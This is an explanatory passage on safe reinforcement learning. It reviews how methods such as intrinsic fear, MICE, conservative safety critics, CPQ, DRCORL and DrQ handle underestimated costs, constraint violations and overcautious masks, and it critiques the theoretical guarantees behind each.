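Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) argue in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that this threatens deep Q-networks even if they keep every experience. If an agent has 100 violations early in training and none afterwards, violations make up one in 100,000 of its stored experiences after ten million steps. With batches of 32, about one update in 3,000 includes a violation.

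The simplest test is a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 at each step, with some random variation. The reward at each step equals the position, so it increases toward the top, but a player who passes the top falls off and the episode ends. A good policy moves right until near the top and then turns back. A deep Q-network with 128 hidden units learned such a policy quickly, but after further training it always moved right. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the network kept failing at a constant rate.

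The second model that Lipton and colleagues trained as a warning, which they call the fear model, estimates the probability F of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It keeps its own store of dangerous states, which make up half of every training batch, however rarely the agent now meets them. The target for the Q-values becomes

$$r + \max_b Q(y,b) - \lambda\,F(y)$$

where λ here is a fixed weight. In Adventure Seeker, with a warning distance of five steps and a weight of 40, all the agents stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, a warning distance of five steps sometimes came too late to save the pole, so the researchers used 20.

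The loss in performance is limited if a good policy seldom enters the danger zone. For rewards between 0 and 1, an accurate fear model provably lowers the average reward per step by at most the weight λ times the probability that the best policy is in the danger zone. With a weight of 40 and a probability of 1 per cent, the bound is 0.4.

Forgetting may not explain all of the failures. Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling catastrophic experiences from the buffer more often. This kept the agent training on the danger, but it didn't improve on the ordinary network. They concluded that the agent needs a warning some distance ahead of the danger. Their method also subtracts the weight λ when a catastrophe happens, so part of the improvement may come from an ordinary penalty. On the Atari game Seaquest, agents with the fear model scored higher but died about as often as those without it.

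### Measuring the underestimate

Few studies check cost estimates against the harm that follows. Gao and colleagues did so for two algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian. CPO changes the policy in small steps and predicts whether each step will keep the cost within the limit. PID Lagrangian is a multiplier method that also responds to how far the cost is above the limit and how fast it is rising. At various points in training, they ran 1,000 episodes with the current policy, averaged the discounted costs and compared the result with the algorithm's own estimate. Such an average is accurate to about 3 per cent of the spread between episodes. Both algorithms consistently underestimated the cost, by amounts that Gao and colleagues plot and describe as significant.

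Their remedy, MICE, keeps a memory of states in which the agent recently incurred a cost. Each new state receives an extra "intrinsic" cost that depends on its distance l from the ten most similar states in memory:

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{l_i^2 + \xi}}, \qquad \xi = 0.001$$

Before the program rescales the numbers, a state identical to all ten gets a score of 3.16, and one at a distance of 1 from each gets 0.1. The target for the cost value is c + βc^I plus the discounted cost of what follows. The factor β rises when the agent's estimate is below the average cost of recent episodes and falls when it is above. The βc^I term raises the estimates mainly near known dangers and leaves the rest of the environment largely unaffected.

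Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four tasks in which simulated robots run under a speed limit. They ran each method six times, for ten million steps per run, with a cost limit of 25. MICE exceeded the limit much less than the standard methods and earned similar or higher rewards. On the running tasks, its average cost stayed below the limit throughout training. Two earlier methods designed for zero violations were about as safe but earned lower rewards. MICE also shrank the underestimate of cost towards zero, whereas taking the higher of two separately trained cost estimates only reduced it.

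To test whether any increase in the cost estimate would work, the researchers replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. The agents earned less reward, and those with a constant of 5 broke the limit more often than those with 3. So it matters where the extra cost is added. But the experiment doesn't show that the agents became safer because their estimates were corrected. Extra cost near past violations also penalizes the agent for approaching them, much as the fear model does, and would discourage it even if its original estimates were right.

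The theory behind MICE gives weaker support than the experiments. The convergence proof assumes that the agent stores its cost values in a table and visits every state and action infinitely often, but under those conditions ordinary chance errors would disappear without the correction. The proof also requires the correction to fade, so the formula for β includes a factor γⁿ at the nth update. With γ = 0.99, this factor is below 1 per cent by the 500th update, even if the network still underestimates the cost. A separate theorem bounds the cost after one policy update. With the settings in the experiments, the bound is the budget minus the total intrinsic cost, plus about 1,400 times the largest average increase in cost that the new actions cause in any state. An increase of 0.1 would allow the cost to exceed the budget of 25 by 140, before subtracting the intrinsic cost.

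The experiments all used actor-critic agents with continuous actions, in which one network picks the action and others estimate values. The cost networks in MICE estimate the values of states, and their targets don't take a minimum over actions. The inequality that Gao and colleagues use to introduce the problem therefore can't directly explain the underestimates they measured. One possible cause is selection by the policy. Another is delay, since an estimate that lags behind the policy's rising costs will be too low.

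For Q-learning with a finite list of actions, the inequality applies directly if the cost target takes a minimum. The calculations for multipliers and learned masks apply if the agent uses its cost estimates to choose actions. The measured underestimates and the success of MICE don't necessarily carry over. Li and colleagues think the memory could in principle work for agents that learn from a replay buffer, and the formula for the intrinsic cost doesn't require continuous actions.

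The measurement is easy to repeat with a deep Q-network. A designer can freeze the agent, run 1,000 episodes and compare the average discounted cost with the estimate. This works well for frequent, minor costs but poorly for rare disasters. If the agent fails once in 1,000 episodes on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that the test will contain no failures, and an estimate of zero would then match the result.

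## Whether caution in the estimates can restore the constraint

If an agent breaks its constraint because its cost estimates are too low, a designer can try to make them too high instead. Gao and colleagues did this near places where the agent had recently caused harm. Other methods raise the estimates for unfamiliar actions, train several estimates and use the upper end of their range, or tighten the limit to leave a margin for error. Most of these methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantees differ considerably.

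### What a guarantee can promise

Guo and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which allow no violation at any step, from soft ones, which only limit an expected cost. Some methods offer something in between, a limit that holds with high probability. The difference is easiest to see for a fleet of delivery robots that makes 1,000 trips:

| Guarantee | What it allows in 1,000 trips |
|---|---|
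| No violation at any step | None |
| At most 1 per cent of trips contain a violation, with 95 per cent confidence | About 10 trips with a violation, or more if the guarantee is among the 5 per cent that fail |
| At most 0.01 violations per trip on average | About 10 violations, possibly all on one trip |

It also matters whether risk is measured per decision or per trip, because a 1 per cent risk at each decision can add up to far more over a whole trip.

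### Overestimating the chance of failure

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic (a network that estimates values) to overestimate the probability that the agent will fail. The environment reports only whether the agent has failed, so the agent has to fail a few times before the critic can learn anything.

Their update reverses conservative Q-learning, a method for recorded data that lowers the Q-values of actions the policy favours but the data rarely contain. The critic minimises

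$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{buffer}}[Q_c] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[Q_c]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{buffer}}\big[(Q_c-\text{target})^2\big]$$

where α is now a weight, not a learning rate. The squared error is ordinary learning. The first part raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the replay buffer.

In a table, one can solve for the minimum directly. Let π(a) be the probability that the policy takes action a in some state, and μ(a) the share of recorded visits to that state in which the agent took it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

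$$Q_c(a) = \text{target} + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}-1\right)$$

This correction is never negative when averaged over the policy's own choices, so the critic is cautious on average. But it lowers the estimate for any action that is less frequent under the policy than in the buffer. Suppose the agent in the three-state example crossed on half of its recorded visits to B and waited on the rest, and now always waits. With α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the estimated cost of crossing falls from 1 to 0.5 and that of waiting rises from 0 to 0.5. A limit of 0.5 permits both, so an agent that takes the permitted action with the highest reward crosses. The problem is worst for a greedy agent, because its policy gives every action but one a probability of zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used continuous actions and stochastic policies, for which the shift is usually less abrupt.

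Their agent checks each action before taking it. It draws an action from its policy and accepts it if the estimated probability of failure is at most

$$(1-\gamma)(d - f)$$

where d is the tolerated probability of failure and f is the average number of failures per episode in the previous batch. With d at 3 per cent, γ = 0.99 and no recent failures, the threshold is only 0.03 per cent. If the agent failed in one of the last 20 episodes, the threshold is negative and no valid probability can pass.

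The guarantee limits the probability of failure after each policy update. With high probability,

$$P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; d + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,A$$

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the added risk of an action. The number δ limits how much the policy can change in one update, and A is the largest average change in risk that the new actions cause in any state. The overestimate Δ has to outweigh the last term.

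With the settings used in the experiments, caution in the estimates couldn't restore the constraint in the worst case. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the factor in front of A is about 1,400. Bharadhwaj and colleagues allow for A being as large as 2, which requires Δ to be above 28. But the added risk of an action is a difference between two probabilities, so if the estimates stay between 0 and 1, Δ can't exceed 2. Meeting the condition would require a δ about 200 times smaller in the policy updates. The same condition is needed for a further theorem, under which total failures grow only with the square root of the training time if the limit d shrinks on a suitable schedule.

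The experimental results are better than this suggests. The researchers tested five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. They compared the conservative critic with an ordinary learner, one with a penalty of 10 for failing, the constrained method CPO, and a method with 20 safety critics but no deliberate overestimate. The conservative critic had up to 50 per cent fewer failures than earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or higher reward. CPO and the 20 critics also brought failures close to zero, but later in training.

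Stricter limits reduced failures further and slowed the growth in reward. Even with a limit of zero, the agents failed quite a few times, mostly early on, and failures took about 500 episodes to drop below the limits. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors in the untrained critic. They also found nearly the same performance when α, the weight on caution, was 0.05, 0.5 or 5. If a hundredfold change in that weight makes so little difference, some of the benefit may come from checking actions before taking them, whether or not the estimates are too high.

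### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

For agents that learn only from recordings, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue against raising the cost of everything the policy does. That harms performance when the data already cover the policy's actions. Their method, CPQ, raises the cost only of actions that are absent from the data:

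$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q_c-\text{target})^2\big] - w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}[Q_c]$$

The weight w rises automatically until the unfamiliar actions have an estimated cost of at least 1.5 times the limit. A second network learns to compress each recorded action into a short code, and the program treats an action as unfamiliar if its code looks unusual.

Keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour is simpler, but it also copies the violations. If the recorded agent crossed on half of its visits to B, a close imitation crosses about half the time too. Deleting every unsafe episode removes the crossings but may also remove high-reward actions that came before them. CPQ can combine the good parts of different episodes.

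It does this by changing the reward target as well:

$$r + \gamma\,\mathbb{1}\big[Q_c(y,b)\le d\big]\,Q(y,b)$$

The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the next action b is within the limit and 0 otherwise, so an unsafe or unfamiliar action contributes nothing. In the three-state example, going left is then worth 1 if the agent waits and 0 if it crosses, so the agent goes right, which is worth 2.

Counting an unsafe action as 0 works only because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. Suppose the three rewards were each 3 lower, making them 0 for crossing, −2 for waiting and −1 for going right. The forbidden action still counts as 0, which is now the highest value, so the agent goes left and crosses. A masked target doesn't have this problem because it leaves crossing out of the maximum.

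CPQ constrains only expected cost. It also relies on the data as recorded, so if a risky action appears once and happens to go well, CPQ treats that action as familiar and low-cost.

Xu and colleagues report that CPQ satisfied its constraints and outperformed several other methods on simulated control tasks. Guo and colleagues later got much more uneven results from CPQ when they compared it with their own method, DRCORL, on four legged robots with continuous actions. In the table, a reward of 0 matches that of the worst recorded episode and 1 matches that of the best, while a cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

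| Robot | Imitating the data: reward (cost) | CPQ: reward (cost) | DRCORL: reward (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 (4.36) | −1.01 (0.00) | 0.88 (0.89) |
| Half-cheetah | 0.98 (19.04) | 0.71 (14.7) | 0.86 (0.00) |
| Hopper | 0.76 (12.14) | 0.57 (0.00) | 0.68 (0.79) |
| Walker | 0.78 (5.38) | 0.08 (0.96) | 0.74 (0.30) |

CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, but this guarantees neither safety nor a useful policy. On the ant it earned less reward than the worst recorded episode, and on the half-cheetah its cost was almost 15 times the limit.

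### Using the upper end of several estimates

DRCORL trains four cost networks and uses their average plus a margin that grows with their disagreement:

$$Q_c^{\text{upper}} = \text{mean}(Q_c^1,\dots,Q_c^4) + 2\times\text{standard deviation}(Q_c^1,\dots,Q_c^4)$$

Guo and colleagues average this number over recorded states and compare the average with the cost budget, rather than using the number to block single actions. If the average is well below the budget, the next update increases reward, and if it is well above, the next update reduces cost. Near the budget, the update combines the two directions after removing the part of each that conflicts with the other.

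The margin is useful only if disagreement between the estimates reflects their error. If the four errors are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, the upper estimate falls below the true cost only about 2 per cent of the time. Networks trained on the same recordings are unlikely to have independent errors. Suppose crossing has a true cost of 1 and the limit is 0.5. Estimates of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 average 0.35, and adding the margin gives 0.57, which is above the limit. Estimates of 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36 have a similar average, 0.33, but they are closer together, so the upper estimate is only 0.37, which is below the limit.

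The accompanying theory gives little reassurance about this. One bound limits how much more a policy close to the recorded behaviour can cost than that behaviour. For costs of at most 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and a policy difference of 0.01 on a standard measure, the limit is around 1,400 or more, although the total discounted cost can't exceed 100. A second theorem bounds the expected cost of a weighted mixture of all the policies from training, not the final one. It also assumes data varied enough to evaluate costs accurately, and an agent with unfamiliar actions lacks such data.

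On the four robots, DRCORL always stayed within its limit. Imitating the data earned between 0.04 and 0.12 more but exceeded the limit every time. These results don't show how much the ensemble contributed, because DRCORL also stays close to the recorded behaviour and trains each cost network to be pessimistic. The researchers varied the cost limit and how strongly DRCORL was pulled towards recorded behaviour, but they report no comparison with and without the ensemble's margin. They acknowledge that zero violations remain hard to achieve from recorded data.

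### Moving the boundary inwards

Kandel and Moura (2020), in *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning*, leave the estimate alone and tighten the constraint. Their algorithm, DrQ, is a form of deep Q-learning with a learned mask and a masked target, so it bears more directly on agents with a finite list of actions. If the rule says that some measurement g must stay at or below zero, DrQ charges a cost of

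$$c = \max(0,\; g + q)$$

The offset q is zero or more. The agent permits an action only if the estimated total of these costs is at most zero.

One of their tests is to charge a simulated battery from 20 to 70 per cent as fast as possible without exceeding 3.6 volts. With an offset of 0.1, costs begin at 3.5 volts. The agent can then learn from a reading of 3.55 volts that it is nearing the limit, whereas a signal that registered only violations would give no warning at that voltage.

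The size of the offset depends on the errors left after each training update, that is, the differences between the cost network's estimates and their targets. A finite sample of errors may miss rare large ones, so Kandel and Moura consider every distribution of errors within a certain Wasserstein distance of the sample. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. They choose the smallest offset that keeps the probability of violation below η for all these distributions. After ℓ errors, the distance is

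$$\rho = D\sqrt{\frac{2}{\ell}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-b}}$$

where D is the width of the range of possible errors and b is the desired confidence that the true distribution lies within the distance.

A small distance ρ can still require a large offset. Moving a fraction η of the probability by an amount q uses a distance of ηq, so the worst case can shift that fraction by ρ/η, which is 50ρ when η is 2 per cent. With the battery settings, where D is 0.2 volts and b is 98 per cent, reducing the offset to 0.05 volts would take about 313,000 recorded errors. Kandel and Moura first rescale the errors by their spread, which can make the offset much smaller once the errors are small.

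The guarantee would hold if these training errors were the true errors in the cost estimates. They aren't, which is why Kandel and Moura call the guarantee "idealistic". A network can match its targets perfectly even when the targets are too low. They tend to be too low here because DrQ's cost target takes the minimum over the next permitted actions. An action the agent has never tried also produces no training error, even if its cost estimate is wrong.

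They trained ten agents for 25 episodes each. The first episode of each run had no protection, because there were no errors yet from which to calculate an offset. Three of the remaining 240 exploratory episodes (1.25 per cent) contained a violation, and only 0.023 per cent of time steps were violations. This is consistent with η = 2 per cent, but with so few violations the true rate per episode could be between about 0.3 and 3.6 per cent.

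The baseline was an ordinary deep Q-network with a penalty of 1 for each step above 3.6 volts. It violated the limit regularly during training, and six of its ten runs ended with a policy that applied no current. DrQ therefore earned no less reward than this baseline, but a baseline that fails so often is weak. The offset also slows charging. The simulated battery has a series resistance of 0.01 ohms, so an offset of 0.1 volts immediately reduces the permitted current by 10 amperes, out of a maximum of 46.

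### What safe data can teach about danger

All of these methods either let the agent cause harm or rely on recordings, which may contain harm. Some Q-learning methods proposed in 2026 try to avoid unsafe experience altogether. They include a February method that infers unknown constraints from demonstrations, and Safe-support Q-learning, proposed in April. How well such methods can work depends on what can be learned from safe data.

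The simplest rule would be to permit only actions that appear in safe recordings. Suppose the recordings from the three-state example show the agent going both ways in A and always waiting in B. With a masked target, the agent then goes right without estimating any costs. But the rule excludes crossing only because nobody did it in the recordings, which doesn't show that crossing is dangerous. If nobody had gone right either, the agent would have to go left and get only 1.

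Safe recordings can also contain dangerous actions that happened to go well. If an action was used 100 times without a failure, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its probability of failure is below about 3 per cent.

Demonstrations can reveal more if the demonstrator wants as much reward as the rules allow. Suppose an expert always goes right from A and earns 2, although going left and crossing would earn 3. Some rule must forbid going left or crossing, but we can't tell which from trips that start in A. If the expert starts in B and waits for a reward of 1, crossing must be forbidden, though going left may be forbidden too.

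The evidence for a rule is the reward the expert gives up to obey it. If the reward for crossing were only 0.5, the expert would wait anyway, and the agent would learn nothing about crossing from the demonstration. An agent with accurate Q-values would also wait, but a random exploratory move could still make it cross. The inference also assumes that the expert is competent, because the agent would infer a nonexistent rule from someone who goes right out of habit.

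Safe data are most informative when they include how close each action came to the limit. Suppose the risk of a drive is a weighted sum of speed and wetness, with unknown weights and a limit of 0.5. A dry drive at speed 2 has a measured risk of 0.2, so each unit of speed adds 0.1. A drive at the same speed on a wet road, with wetness 1, has a risk of 0.4, so wetness adds 0.2. A drive at speed 4 on the wet road would have a risk of 0.6, which is over the limit, so the agent can rule it out without trying it. If the data had only labeled both drives as safe, the agent could not have learned either weight.

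### How many mistakes it takes to learn a mask

This example also suggests how much harm an agent has to cause when it starts with no data. An October 2026 paper on masked Markov decision processes ties the number of mistakes to the number of unknown dimensions in the rule, when the rule is linear and feedback is exact. The reasoning is easy to follow when the feedback is a numerical cost. Describe each action in each state by a list of n features φ, and let its cost be

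$$c = w_1\varphi_1 + w_2\varphi_2 + \dots + w_n\varphi_n$$

with unknown weights. An action is forbidden if its cost exceeds a known limit, and the agent observes the exact cost of any action it takes.

An agent makes at most n mistakes if it tries an action only when it can't calculate the cost from what it has already seen. It can calculate the cost whenever the action's features are a weighted sum of the features of earlier actions. Every mistake therefore involves features that point in a new independent direction, and there are only n such directions.

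For a lower bound, suppose there are n actions, each with one feature of its own, and the agent can always wait safely instead. Learning the cost of one action gives no information about the others. To find every permitted action, an agent has to try all n, and it makes n mistakes if all are forbidden. An agent that refuses to try one of them avoids that mistake, but loses the reward forever if the action is permitted. This matches the upper bound, so n mistakes are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary.

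If earlier data already determine k of the n directions, the number of possible mistakes falls to n − k. The two safe drives determined both directions of their rule, so no mistakes were possible after them. In a table, by contrast, each state-action pair is its own dimension, so 1,000 forbidden pairs can lead to 1,000 mistakes.

When cost measurements are noisy, the number of mistakes is no longer tied to the number of dimensions, because one observation isn't enough to determine the cost along a direction. Suppose a forbidden action's cost is 0.1 above the limit and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent has to take the action about 68 times to have a 95 per cent chance that the average measured cost is above the limit. Halving the distance to the limit quadruples that number. No finite number of tries gives certainty, so a rule that was exact without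 noise now holds only with high probability.

Errors also grow as the agent extrapolates. In the driving example, the predicted risk of the wet drive at speed 4 is the sum of the two measured risks. If each measurement is 0.05 too low, the prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and the agent permits the drive. Choosing the wrong features can be worse than noise. If risk grows with the square of speed, as braking distance does, a linear rule fitted to slow drives greatly underestimates the risk of fast ones.

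The bound can also fail without noise if the feedback is only yes or no. Suppose a rule forbids every speed above an unknown limit, and the agent learns only whether each drive broke the rule. If it gets the chance to drive at 90, then 80, then 70, it may make a mistake each time, although the limit is the only unknown.

### When caution permits nothing

The main objection to pessimism is that it can leave the agent with no permitted action. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report that in their method a larger overestimate improves the theoretical bounds, but if the critic's estimates are too high for every action, the agent keeps drawing new actions and never moves. DrQ can get stuck for a different reason. Kandel and Moura note that it eventually removes any action with a non-zero probability of violation, which is also the weakness of a worst-case mask.

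Excessive caution can also be permanent, because the agent never tries the blocked actions. In DrQ, measurement noise can keep the offset above zero no matter how long training continues, which may permanently exclude some safe actions.

When no action is permitted, both methods take the one with the lowest estimated cost. Bharadhwaj and colleagues do this after 100 draws. This fallback keeps the agent moving and gives it new data about at least one action, but it no longer enforces the limit. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee therefore fails early in training, though they found that it held for most of it.

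The fallback works if the estimates rank the actions correctly, even if their values are wrong. If an overcautious agent in B estimates the cost of waiting at 0.6 and the cost of crossing at 1.6, a limit of 0.5 blocks both, and the fallback correctly picks waiting. But pessimism doesn't always raise all estimates equally. With the conservative update and a weight of 0.6, an agent that had crossed on half of its recorded visits to B and now always waited would estimate the cost of waiting at 0.6 and the cost of crossing at 0.4, so the mask would permit only crossing.

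A designer who knows a safe action can avoid relying on the estimates at this point by always permitting that action, as Kalweit and colleagues did with staying in lane. Doing nothing is only sometimes safe. A battery charger can apply no current without causing harm, although charging takes longer, but a car that stops in the middle of a motorway may cause a crash.
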